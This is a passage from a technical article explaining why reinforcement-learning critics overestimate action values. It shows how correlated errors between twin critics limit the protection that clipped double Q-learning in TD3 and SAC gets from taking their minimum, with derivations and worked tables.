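# Correlated errors between twin critics and the limits of taking the minimum

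## Why critics overestimate, and what a second critic is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents, especially those that control simulated or real robots, learn both how to act and how to estimate the long-run reward of each action. These estimates tend to be too high, and training then steers the agent toward actions whose estimated value is partly error. A standard remedy is to train two estimators, called twin critics, and use the lower of their two values. This removes the mistake when only one critic overrates an action, but not when both overrate it by the same amount, so the benefit of a second critic depends on how similar the two critics' errors are.

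### The parts of an actor-critic agent

Hopper is a common test task in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling over. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* s (the joint angles, the height of the body, and the speeds of both) and chooses an *action* a (how hard each motor in the leg turns). The simulator then gives a reward r, which is larger when the robot moves forward faster, and the next state s′. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, often 0.99.

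A *critic* is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The *actor* is that policy, a neural network that maps each state to an action. Training adjusts the actor toward actions for which the critic's estimate is high.

Nobody can hand the critic the correct answers, so it learns from its own estimates one step later. The return from this moment equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state, and this gives the critic a number to aim at, the *target*:

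y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the actor would take in s′. If the robot has just earned a reward of 1 and the critic puts the next state and action at 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and training moves Q(s, a) toward 10.9.

Two more components keep training stable. A *replay buffer* stores the agent's past steps as records (s, a, r, s′), and each update uses a random batch of them. A *target network* is a slow-moving copy of the critic that supplies the value Q(s′, a′). Without it, each update to the critic would also shift the value the critic is trained to match.

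### How estimates that are right on average give a value that is too high

Suppose the robot has three possible actions in some state, each really worth 10. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But an agent that takes the highest of the three as the value of the state will get 10.85 on average, because the highest estimate usually has a positive error. If the estimates are 9.4, 10.9 and 10.2, for example, the agent picks the second action and values the state at 10.9, though that action is worth no more than the other two.

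Q-learning, the classical algorithm for a small set of actions, makes this choice at every update, because its target is r plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the resulting overestimation as a main cause of failures when Q-learning works with approximate values. If the errors of m actions are uniform between −ε and ε, their analysis gives an overestimate of up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) per target, or γε/2 for three actions.

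Overestimation does not require the errors to be random or independent across actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved a lower bound that assumes neither. If all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates average zero across the actions but have mean squared error C > 0, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With three actions, the overestimate is smallest for a given C when two estimates are too high by x and one is too low by 2x, and the maximum is still too high by x.

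They also produced overestimation without any noise. For each of ten actions, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at a few sampled states, leaving out different states for each action. All ten actions had the same true value, but the highest of the ten curves lay above it almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial that passed through every sample point made the overestimation worse because it swung further between the points. A neural network critic is similar in that it is flexible and accurate mainly where it has data.

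The target then carries the error back to earlier states. If the critic overvalues the next state by 0.85, the target for the state before it is too high by 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.84, the one before that by 0.83, and so on with little loss. Choosing among noisy estimates at each earlier state also adds a new error. If every state offered three equal actions with errors of the size assumed above, the accumulated bias b would settle where b = γ(b + 0.85). At γ = 0.99, that is about 84, for actions worth 10. This is an extreme case, because real errors shrink as data come in, but it indicates how a bias of less than one unit per step can grow much larger than the value itself.

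Van Hasselt (2010) illustrated overestimation with roulette in *Double Q-learning*. The player can make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about five cents, or stop playing, which earns nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a common setting of the learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The estimates are too high by almost exactly the same amount because all the bets lead back to the same state, so their updates all include the same inflated maximum.

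In practice, the errors differ between states and between actions, so the targets also carry a false ranking of the actions back to earlier states. An error that raised all values equally would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN (the deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning with a neural network) on Atari video games, its value estimates consistently ended up much higher than the discounted returns it obtained. In two games with extreme overestimation, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

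### The same bias with an actor in place of a maximum

A robot's motors have a continuous range of settings, so the agent cannot list its actions and pick the one the critic values most. Instead, the actor changes in small steps, each in a direction that raises the critic's value. It is less obvious that this creates the same bias, but *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that it does. The proof compares two small steps from the same starting point, one in a direction that raises the critic's value and the other in a direction that raises the true value, which nobody knows.

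For a small enough step, the uphill direction of a function raises that function at least as much as any other direction does. So the critic's estimate is at least as high after the critic's step as after the true step, and the true value is at least as high after the true step as after the critic's step. Now assume that, averaged over states, the critic does not undervalue the actor that took the true step. The inequalities then link up:

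critic's estimate after the critic's step ≥ critic's estimate after the true step ≥ true value after the true step ≥ true value after the critic's step.

The first term is what the critic predicts for the actor that training produces, and the last is what that actor actually earns. The proof covers one small step and depends on its assumption, and the overestimate per step may be tiny. But the error can grow through a loop in which an overrated action attracts the actor, the actor's choice enters the next targets, and those targets raise the rating of the states that lead there. OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, a tutorial page, describes this as a common way for DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) to fail. DDPG is the earlier one-critic agent that the twin-critic agents were developed from.

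### One estimator to choose, another to evaluate

In the three-action example, the overestimate arises because the same errors affect both the choice of action and its estimated value. Van Hasselt's remedy was to add a second set of estimates, made from separate data. Estimator A picks the action that looks best, and estimator B supplies its value. B's errors don't affect the choice, so B's estimate of the chosen action is 10 on average, which removes the bias of 0.85. When the true values differ, the method can underestimate the value of the best action, because A sometimes picks an inferior action and B's estimate of that action is unbiased.

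Double Q-learning applies this to targets. It keeps two value functions and flips a coin at each step to decide which to update. If the coin selects Q_A, the target uses the action that Q_A rates highest in the next state but takes that action's value from Q_B. The roles are reversed if the coin selects Q_B. Each function therefore learns from its own share of the experience, a condition that van Hasselt stresses. On the roulette problem, the method approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning, with no significant underestimation.

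The benefit depends on B's errors being unrelated to A's. The *error correlation* ρ is the correlation between the two estimators' errors, not between their values, which should be highly correlated because both estimate the same true values. If the errors in the three-action example are normal, of equal size and correlated at ρ, then B's value for the action that A picks is too high by 0.85ρ on average. The second estimator therefore removes half of the bias at ρ = 0.5, but only a tenth at ρ = 0.9.

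Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed for deep networks, is simple because it trains no second network, but it leaves a good deal of correlation between selecting an action and evaluating it. The current network selects the action, and the target network, which DQN already keeps, evaluates it. Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledged that the two are "not fully decoupled", though the change brought DQN's value estimates much closer to its real returns. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, attribute the remaining overestimation to the target network being a delayed copy of the current one. Their method trains two value functions, and it overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 Atari games.

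With an actor, the delayed copy helps even less. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the analogous target, in which the current actor chooses a′ and the target critic values it, and found little improvement. They attribute this to the policy changing slowly, which keeps the current and target networks too similar to serve as independent estimators. In DQN a small change in the values can switch the choice to a quite different action, whereas an actor shifts its action only slightly at each update. With their settings, the target network moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the current critic at each of its updates, so it takes about 140 of them to close half of any gap. If the current critic overrates the action an actor has just moved to, the target critic will therefore overrate it by nearly as much.

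They then went back to the original scheme, with two trained critics and two actors. Actor 1 is trained to maximize critic 1's estimate, and critic 2 evaluates actor 1's actions in the target for critic 1. The second pair works the same way with the roles swapped. This reduced overestimation further but did not eliminate it. They explain that the critics are "not entirely independent", because each learns from targets computed with the other and both use the same replay buffer. In some states, the critic used in the target therefore increases the error, because it gives the action an even higher value than the critic the actor was trained to maximize, whose value is probably too high already.

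### Clipped double Q-learning

Their fix was to let the second critic lower the value but never raise it, by taking the minimum of the two. The name for this rule is clipped double Q-learning, and the agent built on it is TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG). One round of TD3's training goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 stored steps (s, a, r, s′) at random from the replay buffer.
2. For each, take the action a′ that a slow-moving copy of the actor chooses in s′, and add a little random noise, so that a narrow false peak in a critic has less influence.
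3. Compute the values Q₁(s′, a′) and Q₂(s′, a′) with the two target critics.
4. Form a single target, y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).
5. Move both Q₁(s, a) and Q₂(s, a) toward y.
6. In every second round, move the actor a step uphill on Q₁ and move all the target networks slightly toward the current ones.

If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the true value of the next state and action is 10, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If two critics estimate the next value at 10.9 and 10.2, the first alone gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 10.9 = 11.79, while the minimum gives 11.10, which removes most of the error. If the second critic's estimate were 10.8 instead, the minimum would give 11.69, only slightly better than the first critic alone.

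Both critics receive the same target y. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this to reduce computation, since training one actor instead of two let them reuse its target for the second critic. Nagarajan and colleagues list four departures from Double Q-learning: one target for both value functions, the minimum in that target, one policy that chooses the action for both, and the same batches of data for both. The critics therefore share a target, a policy and data, all of which Double Q-learning kept separate. The remark that the critics are "not entirely independent" referred to the version with two actors and two targets, so it applies more strongly to the published algorithm.

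The proof that clipped double Q-learning converges makes the consequence plain. It concerns the simplest setting, where a table stores a separate value for every state and action. Each update moves both entries a fraction α of the way toward y, so y cancels out of their difference:

Q₂ − Q₁ becomes (1 − α)(Q₂ − Q₁).

With enough visits, the gap between the two critics' values goes to zero. Their minimum then equals Q₁, so the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, which is known to converge to the optimal values. The proof therefore relies on the twins becoming identical. This is harmless with a table and unlimited data, because the errors vanish too. Neural networks do not follow the equation exactly, because an update in one state also changes the values in others, but training still pulls the two critics' values together in the same way.

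### Which critic the actor climbs

TD3's actor is trained to maximize Q₁ alone. The second critic affects it only indirectly, through the targets. If Q₁ overestimates some action and Q₂ does not, the actor still moves toward that action. Q₁ is corrected only later, when the action appears as a′ in a target and Q₂'s lower value pulls Q₁ down.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the other widely used agent with twin critics, differs on this point. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, use the minimum in the critics' target and again in the actor's own objective. The actor adjusts its probabilities π(a|s) so as to lower the average of

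α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)),

where the first term rewards the actor for staying random and α (here a weight, unrelated to the learning rate above) sets how much that counts. An action that only one critic overrates holds no special attraction for this actor. For SAC the dangerous actions are those that both critics overrate, and so the error correlation bears on the actor directly as well as through the targets. Haarnoja and colleagues write that they train the two critics independently. That is true of the weights, but both critics again learn from the minimum of the two. They report that SAC could learn even a simulated humanoid with one critic, and that the second made training significantly faster, especially on the harder tasks.

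### What the measurements found, and what the minimum guarantees

To find out whether overestimation occurs in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues tracked agents over a million time steps on Hopper and on Walker2d, a similar task with a two-legged robot. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the discounted return the current policy obtained, averaged over 1,000 episodes that began in states from the replay buffer. DDPG clearly overestimated on both tasks. The actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated by a similar amount, the version of Double Q-learning with two actors did better, and clipped double Q-learning removed most of the bias. This is good evidence about the average error, but positive and negative errors can cancel in an average, and training pushes the actor toward actions whose errors are positive.

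The same paper compares the agents' performance with each kind of target, leaving TD3's other changes in place. The figures are average returns late in training, over ten trials. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs.

| Target used by Fujimoto and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
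| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning, two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN, delayed copy | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum of two critics gave almost five times the return of a single critic on Ant, and more than three quarters more on Hopper and Walker2d. Adding a second critic without taking the minimum helped much less, and on Hopper it didn't help at all. On HalfCheetah, the delayed copy did better and the minimum gave no improvement. The minimum therefore clearly helped on three of the four tasks, even though the critics shared their target and their data.

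Taking the minimum has a narrower guarantee, which Fujimoto and colleagues state as follows: the target cannot introduce any overestimation beyond that of the standard target, which uses Q₁ alone. This is true because the lower of Q₁ and Q₂ is never above Q₁, and it holds at every error correlation, including ρ = 1. But the guarantee compares the target with another estimate, not with the true value. It also covers only a single target, computed from the current critics, and does not bound their estimates over many rounds of training. If both critics overrate the next action by 5, the target is too high by 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, as it would be with one critic, and the guarantee still holds.

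## Theory: the minimum of two correlated errors

The guarantee for clipped double Q-learning does not determine how far the target is from the true value. If the critics' errors are normally distributed, a short formula gives the average distance in terms of the errors' mean, size and correlation. This formula applies only to actions that were not chosen for their high value. An actor does choose actions this way, which changes the result enough to require a separate calculation.

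### The expected minimum

Suppose an action's true value is Q, and the two critics estimate it at Q + e₁ and Q + e₂. The lower estimate is Q + min(e₁, e₂), so its error is min(e₁, e₂). Let e₁ and e₂ be jointly normal with correlation ρ, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A positive μ means both critics overestimate the action's value on average.

The minimum of any two numbers is their average less half the gap between them:

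min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2.

For errors of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.55 and half the gap is 0.35, which leaves 0.2. For the critics, the average of the two errors has expectation μ. The difference e₁ − e₂ is normal with mean zero and variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s is s√(2/π) on average, or about 0.8s. Half of that, with s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), gives the reduction:

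E[min(e₁, e₂)] = μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

*Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (He and Hou, 2020) derives the case μ = 0 and ρ = 0 from the same identity. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for correlated errors whose standard deviations may differ. With equal means, the reduction is θ/√(2π), where θ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂, which equals the expression above when σ₁ = σ₂. The 2021 paper's printed formula for unequal means has a sign error. If one critic's mean error is far above the other's, it returns the higher mean instead of the lower. The sign error has no effect when the means are equal, which is the case the paper goes on to use.

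The minimum still overestimates when both errors are positive, and its average error doesn't show how often this happens. To find the probability for μ = 0, we can write e₂ as ρe₁ plus an independent remainder, then plot e₁ against the remainder with both scaled to the same spread. The points form a circular cloud. Those where both errors are positive fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ) out of 2π, so the probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

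| Error correlation ρ | Average reduction | Share of the reduction at ρ = 0 | Chance that both errors are positive (μ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564σ | 100% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.399σ | 71% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.178σ | 32% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.056σ | 10% | 48% |

The reduction is proportional to the square root of 1 − ρ, so it falls slowly at first. It halves by ρ = 0.75, and about a third remains at ρ = 0.9. The last column can also be read as the probability that critic 2 overrates an action given that critic 1 does, which rises from 50 percent at ρ = 0 to 86 percent at ρ = 0.9.

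These results depend little on the normal distribution. For any error distribution, the average gap between the two errors cannot exceed the root-mean-square gap, which is σ√(2(1 − ρ)) when the means and standard deviations are equal. The reduction therefore cannot exceed σ√((1 − ρ)/2), or 0.224σ at ρ = 0.9, so a different error distribution could not restore much of the protection. For independent errors with the same distribution, a standard bound caps the reduction at σ/√3, or 0.577σ. Uniform errors reach this cap. For errors spread evenly between −δ and δ, σ is δ/√3, and He and Hou's result is a reduction of δ/3. The normal value of 0.564σ is slightly lower.

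Whether the two errors are equal in size matters more. If critic 2's error is always twice critic 1's, then ρ = 1, yet the minimum still takes critic 1's error when both are positive and critic 2's when both are negative. The average reduction is 0.4 times the standard deviation of critic 1's error. However, twin critics have the same architecture and training procedure, so there is little reason to expect their errors to differ much in size.

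### Common and private error

When ρ is zero or positive, each error splits into a part that both critics have and a part that only one has:

e₁ = μ + c + p₁ and e₂ = μ + c + p₂.

Here c, p₁ and p₂ are independent with mean zero. The variance of c is ρσ², and that of each p is (1 − ρ)σ². The *common error* is μ + c, and p₁ and p₂ are the *private errors*. Because the common error is the same number in both expressions, it passes straight through the minimum:

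min(e₁, e₂) = μ + c + min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose μ is 0, the common error c is 1.2, and the private errors are 0.3 and −0.2. The critics are then too high by 1.5 and 1.0, so the minimum is too high by 1.0. If c were 50 with the same private errors, the minimum would be too high by 49.8. At ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1, c has a standard deviation of 0.95, and the private errors, which are the part the minimum acts on, each have a standard deviation of only 0.32.

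*RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on controlling bus fleets, states the same relation for any number of critics. The minimum's error equals the error of the critics' mean minus a deduction, which for two critics is half the gap between them. This identity has a computer-checked proof. According to the paper, more noise shared by identical critics creates no deduction, and removing the deduction to correct underestimation raises the target without necessarily making it more accurate, because the mean may already be too high.

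*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) splits critic error in a related way, into a systematic bias B(s, a) and zero-mean noise from random initial weights and training. The common error can include more than this bias, because two critics trained on the same data can also share chance errors.

An agent can compute the gap Q₁ − Q₂ for any action, but μ and c cancel out of it, so a small gap can mean either that both critics are accurate or that both are wrong by the same amount. This qualifies a benefit that Fujimoto and colleagues claim for the minimum. They point out that the expected minimum of random variables falls as their variance rises, so the minimum should favor states whose values the critics estimate with little variance, and make the policy safer. According to the formula, only the private variance lowers the expected minimum. If one action's errors are independent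 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.99, the minimum lowers the first action's value estimate by 0.56 on average and the second's by 0.17, which penalizes the action with the better estimates more than three times as heavily.

More critics enlarge the deduction but do not touch the common error either. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, take the minimum over N critics, and they approximate its expected value by

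m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) σ,

where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the distribution from which the critics' values come, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Any common error stays inside m. The multiplier of σ is 0.60 for two critics, slightly above the exact 0.564, and 1.56 for ten. An and colleagues measured the deduction for ten critics learning from a fixed HalfCheetah dataset. It was much larger for random actions than for actions from the policy that collected the data, which is the pattern they wanted, because the critics have no data to correct them on unfamiliar actions. But the measurement concerns disagreement, and it cannot show how much error the ten critics had in common.

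If every pair of critics has the same correlation ρ, the deduction for N critics is √(1 − ρ) times the deduction for N independent critics. At ρ = 0.9, it takes 17 critics to match the 0.564σ deduction from two independent critics, and at ρ = 0.99 it would take tens of millions.

The mean μ sets a second limit, because the minimum is too high on average whenever μ exceeds σ√((1 − ρ)/π). A shared upward bias of 0.564σ cancels the whole reduction for independent critics, and a bias of 0.178σ cancels it at ρ = 0.9. Saglam and colleagues solve for σ instead and find that the minimum underestimates when σ is larger than μ√(π/(1 − ρ)). With μ = 1, the errors would need a standard deviation above 1.8 at ρ = 0, above 5.6 at ρ = 0.9 and above 17.7 at ρ = 0.99. Saglam and colleagues conclude that highly correlated critics would not underestimate, but they judge the correlation to be moderate in practice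 and do not report measuring it.

### When one critic picks the action

The analysis so far assumed an action fixed in advance. TD3's actor instead moves toward actions that critic 1 rates highly, which favors actions where e₁ is positive. The figures on selection below are original calculations unless credited to a named paper. These calculations assume μ = 0, several actions with the same true value, and errors that are independent across actions.

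Critic 2's error is ρe₁ plus a remainder unrelated to e₁, so its expected error at the action with the highest Q₁ is ρ times critic 1's, as in the earlier three-action example. With ten equally good actions, the highest of ten normal errors averages 1.54σ, so critic 2 overrates the chosen action by 1.54ρσ on average. Van Hasselt and colleagues simulated the cases ρ = 1 and ρ = 0. The bias of a single update rose with the number of actions when the same normal errors were used to choose and evaluate the action, and it vanished when a second, independent set was used for evaluation.

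When ρ = 0, critic 2's error at the chosen action is an independent draw with mean zero. The larger of the two errors is then the highest of eleven independent draws, which averages 1.586σ. The two errors sum to 1.539σ on average, so the smaller one averages 1.539σ − 1.586σ, or about −0.05σ. Taking the minimum of independent twins therefore almost exactly offsets the effect of choosing among ten actions, leaving a slight underestimate.

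At ρ = 0.9, critic 2's error at the chosen action averages 1.38σ and varies around ρe₁ with a standard deviation of only 0.44σ, so it is seldom much below critic 1's. The minimum is too high by 1.28σ on average, compared with 1.54σ for one critic alone. The second critic therefore removes about a sixth of the overestimation, whereas at ρ = 0.5 it removes a little more than half.

The 0.178σ reduction, which is modest but useful for a fixed action, is small compared with the error that selection adds. With ten actions, a correlation of only 0.05 is enough to change the average error from slightly negative to slightly positive. In the extreme case, where these errors accumulate through the targets without shrinking, the bias at a discount factor of 0.99 would settle at about −5σ for independent critics and +127σ at ρ = 0.9.

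### When the actor climbs the minimum itself

SAC trains its actor to maximize the minimum, which favors actions where both errors are positive. Even when the critics' errors are independent, the highest minimum among ten equally good actions is too high by 0.67σ on average.

The table gives the average error of the minimum for ten equally good actions, for each way the agent can choose among them. If the agent uses a single critic and chooses the action with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high by 1.54σ on average.

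| Error correlation ρ | Action fixed in advance | Action with the highest Q₁ | Action with the highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56σ | −0.05σ | +0.67σ |
| 0.5 | −0.40σ | +0.67σ | +1.00σ |
| 0.9 | −0.18σ | +1.28σ | +1.33σ |
| 0.99 | −0.06σ | +1.47σ | +1.48σ |

The errors in the last column are higher because that actor chooses the action with the highest minimum, which can never be below the minimum of the action critic 1 prefers. This does not mean that an actor should maximize Q₁ instead, because an agent's return depends on the true value of its action, and here all ten actions are equally good. When their true values differ, choosing by the minimum can avoid inferior actions that only one critic overrates.

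A published theorem gives the same result for a different error distribution. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, studied an agent that takes the minimum over N critics for each action and then uses the highest of these minima in its target. They assume that errors are uniform between −τ and τ, and that all M actions have the same true value. The expected bias of the target is then

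γτ(1 − 2t), with t = M(M − 1)⋯1 / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N)⋯(1 + 1/N)].

For two critics and a single action, t is 2/3 and the bias is −γτ/3. The bias is −0.07γτ with two actions, 0.09γτ with three, and 0.46γτ with ten, compared with 0.82γτ for one critic with ten actions. Two independent, unbiased critics therefore overestimate when there are three or more equally good actions. Lan and colleagues conclude that N should be tuned. By their formula, four critics bring the bias for ten actions very close to zero.

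For normal errors, the growth with the number of actions m follows from a short argument. Both errors can exceed a high level t only if their average does too, and the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The chance of this falls roughly as exp(−t²/((1 + ρ)σ²)). Among m independent actions, the highest minimum lies near the level that one action in m exceeds. Setting m times that chance equal to 1 gives

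overestimate ≈ σ√((1 + ρ) ln m).

For one critic, the same argument gives σ√(2 ln m). Taking the minimum of two critics multiplies this by √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 for independent critics and 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. A second critic therefore slows the growth of the overestimate without capping it, and has little effect when the errors are highly correlated.

Both expressions are too high for small m because they keep only the leading term. With ten, a thousand and a million actions, the exact medians are 1.50σ, 3.20σ and 4.83σ for one critic, and 0.65σ, 1.94σ and 3.14σ for independent twins. Searching a million actions against two independent critics therefore gives about the same overestimate as searching a thousand against one. In general, twins with independent errors reduce the effective number of actions from m to roughly its square root. That is a large reduction, but an actor with a continuous,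 multidimensional action space has a great many actions to choose from.

The assumption of independence across actions makes this a pessimistic case. A neural network critic is smooth, so two nearly identical motor settings get nearly identical errors, and a million settings may amount to far fewer separate chances to find an error. *ADDQ* (2025) uses the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which captures this effect for one set of values. For normal variables with the same means, the expected maximum cannot rise when the typical differences between them shrink. The paper uses the inequality to prove a lower bound on the overestimation of Q-learning with normally distributed rewards, and finds that overestimation grows with the variance and the number of actions. An actor also moves uphill in small steps instead of comparing all actions, so it may stop at a lower peak.

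Twin critics with independent errors can therefore still overestimate, either because their errors share a positive mean or because actions are selected strongly enough for a high minimum. There is also no threshold correlation at which twin critics stop working. Each increase in ρ leaves less unshared error for the minimum to act on and makes it more likely that when one critic overrates an action, the other also gives it a high value.

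### Which analyses assume independent errors

Much of the theory of taking minima assumes that the critics are independent. In Lan and colleagues' theorem, this assumption has some support from how the agent learns. At each step, the agent picks one of its N critics at random and updates it on its own random batch of data, which the paper says makes the critics nearly independent. However, all the critics still learn from targets that contain the same minimum.

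Lan and colleagues also account for the larger errors that result from splitting the data. If N critics divide a fixed number of samples equally, each learns from fewer of them, and τ grows with the square root of N. In the figures that follow, τ is the error range of a single critic that learns from all the data. For two critics and ten equally good actions, splitting the data raises the bias from 0.46γτ to 0.65γτ, compared with 0.82γτ for the single critic. Two independent critics that share out the data therefore remove only about a fifth of the overestimation, less than half the reduction calculated without the larger errors.

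Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, drop the uniform distribution but keep independence. Their agent, REDQ, trains N critics, usually ten, and builds each target from the minimum over a random subset, usually two. For a version with tables instead of networks, they assume that errors are independent between critics and have mean zero, but can follow any distribution. They prove that the expected bias depends on the subset's size and not on N. The bias is zero or positive with a subset of one and cannot rise as the subset grows. If the errors have an upper limit, a large enough subset makes the bias negative. This last result fails when the errors are identical, because the minimum over any subset then equals the value of a single critic. REDQ gives its critics separate random starting weights but trains them all toward the same target.

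Saglam and colleagues object to both assumptions in earlier work, including He and Hou's. They reject independence for the reasons Fujimoto and colleagues gave, and they argue that errors with mean zero would leave no bias to correct. They are right about independence but only partly right about the mean, which depends on which actions one averages over. In the ten-action example, every error has mean zero before the choice, and the bias appears only at the action the agent chooses. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction by separating the bias before an update from the bias after it. Once biased targets have trained the critics, though, a positive mean becomes likely even at actions the agent did not select.

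Lee, Han and colleagues (2024) observe in *SPQR* that most algorithms with several critics assume independent, uniform errors. Their test on trained critics rejected independence for most of the data.

The independence assumption remains in use. *Hybrid TD3* (Tran, Canh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a robot-arm agent that chooses a discrete action, such as switching a suction gripper on, together with continuous joint velocities. Tran and colleagues model the critics' errors as normal with the same mean and variance, which under independence gives an expected minimum of μ − σ/√π. They justify the equal means and variances by the critics' identical architecture, shared replay buffer and matching update rules, which are also reasons to expect correlated errors. They acknowledge that the correlation may not be zero, call independence a "standard theoretical idealization", and leave correlated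 errors to future work.

The agent trains on scenes with randomly varied objects, masses and friction. Tran and colleagues argue that this variation makes the values harder to learn, which raises σ and so enlarges the bias term σ/√π. But both critics face the same harder problem, so the variation could mainly raise their common error, and with it ρ. If σ doubled while ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the reduction from taking the minimum would fall from 0.40 to 0.36 of the original σ, even though each critic had become much less accurate.

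The experiments by Tran and colleagues also show how much the mean μ can matter. Two of the methods they compare, HyACC and HyTQC, discard the highest estimates from a larger set, and the theorem predicts a reduction below the mean error for both. Yet both overestimated substantially in the simulated tasks. They attribute this to errors from the actor, which the theorem does not cover because it considers the target in isolation.

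## Shared targets: a derivation, a theorem and an offline comparison

Taking the minimum helps only to the extent that the two critics' errors differ. Training both critics toward the same target steadily removes these differences, even if the target is wrong.

### How a wrong target produces agreement

In the tabular convergence proof for clipped double Q-learning, each update with step size α multiplies the gap between the critics by 1 − α. The shared target cancels out, so the gap shrinks at the same rate whether the target is right or wrong. *Decorrelated Double Q-learning* (Chen, 2020) relies on the same step, although it adds a penalty meant to keep the critics apart.

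Take an action that is really worth 10. The reward is 1, and both critics overrate the next action, with 13.13 as the lower of their two values. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 13.13 = 14. Suppose that no data ever correct the next value, so the target stays at 14. If the critics start at 9 and 12 and α is 0.1, training proceeds as follows:

| Updates | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Gap | Error of the minimum |
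|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 12.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 12.26 | 13.30 | 1.05 | +2.26 |
| 20 | 13.39 | 13.76 | 0.36 | +3.39 |
| 50 | 13.97 | 13.99 | 0.015 | +3.97 |

After 50 updates, the gap between the critics is almost 200 times smaller than at the start, but their minimum has gone from 1 too low to nearly 4 too high. Judging accuracy by the critics' disagreement would make the last estimate seem far more reliable than the first, even though its error is larger.

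The error correlation ρ rises quickly in this process. Suppose that, across many such table entries, the critics' starting errors and the target's error are all independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation. After n updates, each critic's error is w times its own starting error plus (1 − w) times the target's error, where w = (1 − α)ⁿ. The correlation is therefore ρ = (1 − w)²/((1 − w)² + w²). At α = 0.1, it reaches 0.78 after 10 updates and 0.98 after 20.

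Random rewards also add to the error the critics share. When both critics learn from the same transitions, an unusually high reward raises both values equally. With a constant step size of 0.1, each value fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.23 times that of the target, and the fluctuation is identical in both critics. Training the critics on separate batches of data, as Lan and colleagues did, would make part of the fluctuation differ between them.

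With independent targets, each critic learns toward its own yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), so the gap between the critics settles at γ times their gap at the next state and action. If they value the next action at 13.13 and 10.10, their targets are 14 and 11, and they end up 3 apart. With the shared minimum as the target, both would settle at 11. The minimum is 11 in both cases, so sharing the target has not yet weakened the protection against overestimation, but it has removed the gap that showed the critics disagree about the next action's value.

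### Where disagreement survives in a neural network

A network generalizes, so an update for one state and action also changes its values for others. In the idealized case of infinitely many units per layer, a network trains like a linear model with a fixed *neural tangent kernel*, a function that describes exactly how an update at one input changes the prediction at another. The kernel depends on the architecture, not the random starting weights, so twin critics have the same one.

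Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, use this theory to work out what an ensemble learns. If critic i starts as the random function Qᵢ⁰ and trains until it fits the targets y on the data X, its value for any state-action pair x is

Qᵢ(x) = Qᵢ⁰(x) + k(x)·(y − Qᵢ⁰(X)),

where k(x) is a list of weights, one for each pair in the data, that the kernel determines. Subtracting one critic from the other removes y, as in the table:

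gap(x) = starting gap at x − k(x)·(starting gaps on the data).

The two terms on the right are equal for a pair in the data, so the gap is zero. For a pair very unlike anything in the data, the weights are close to zero, and the gap keeps its value from random initialization. The critics therefore disagree mainly on pairs unlike those in the data.

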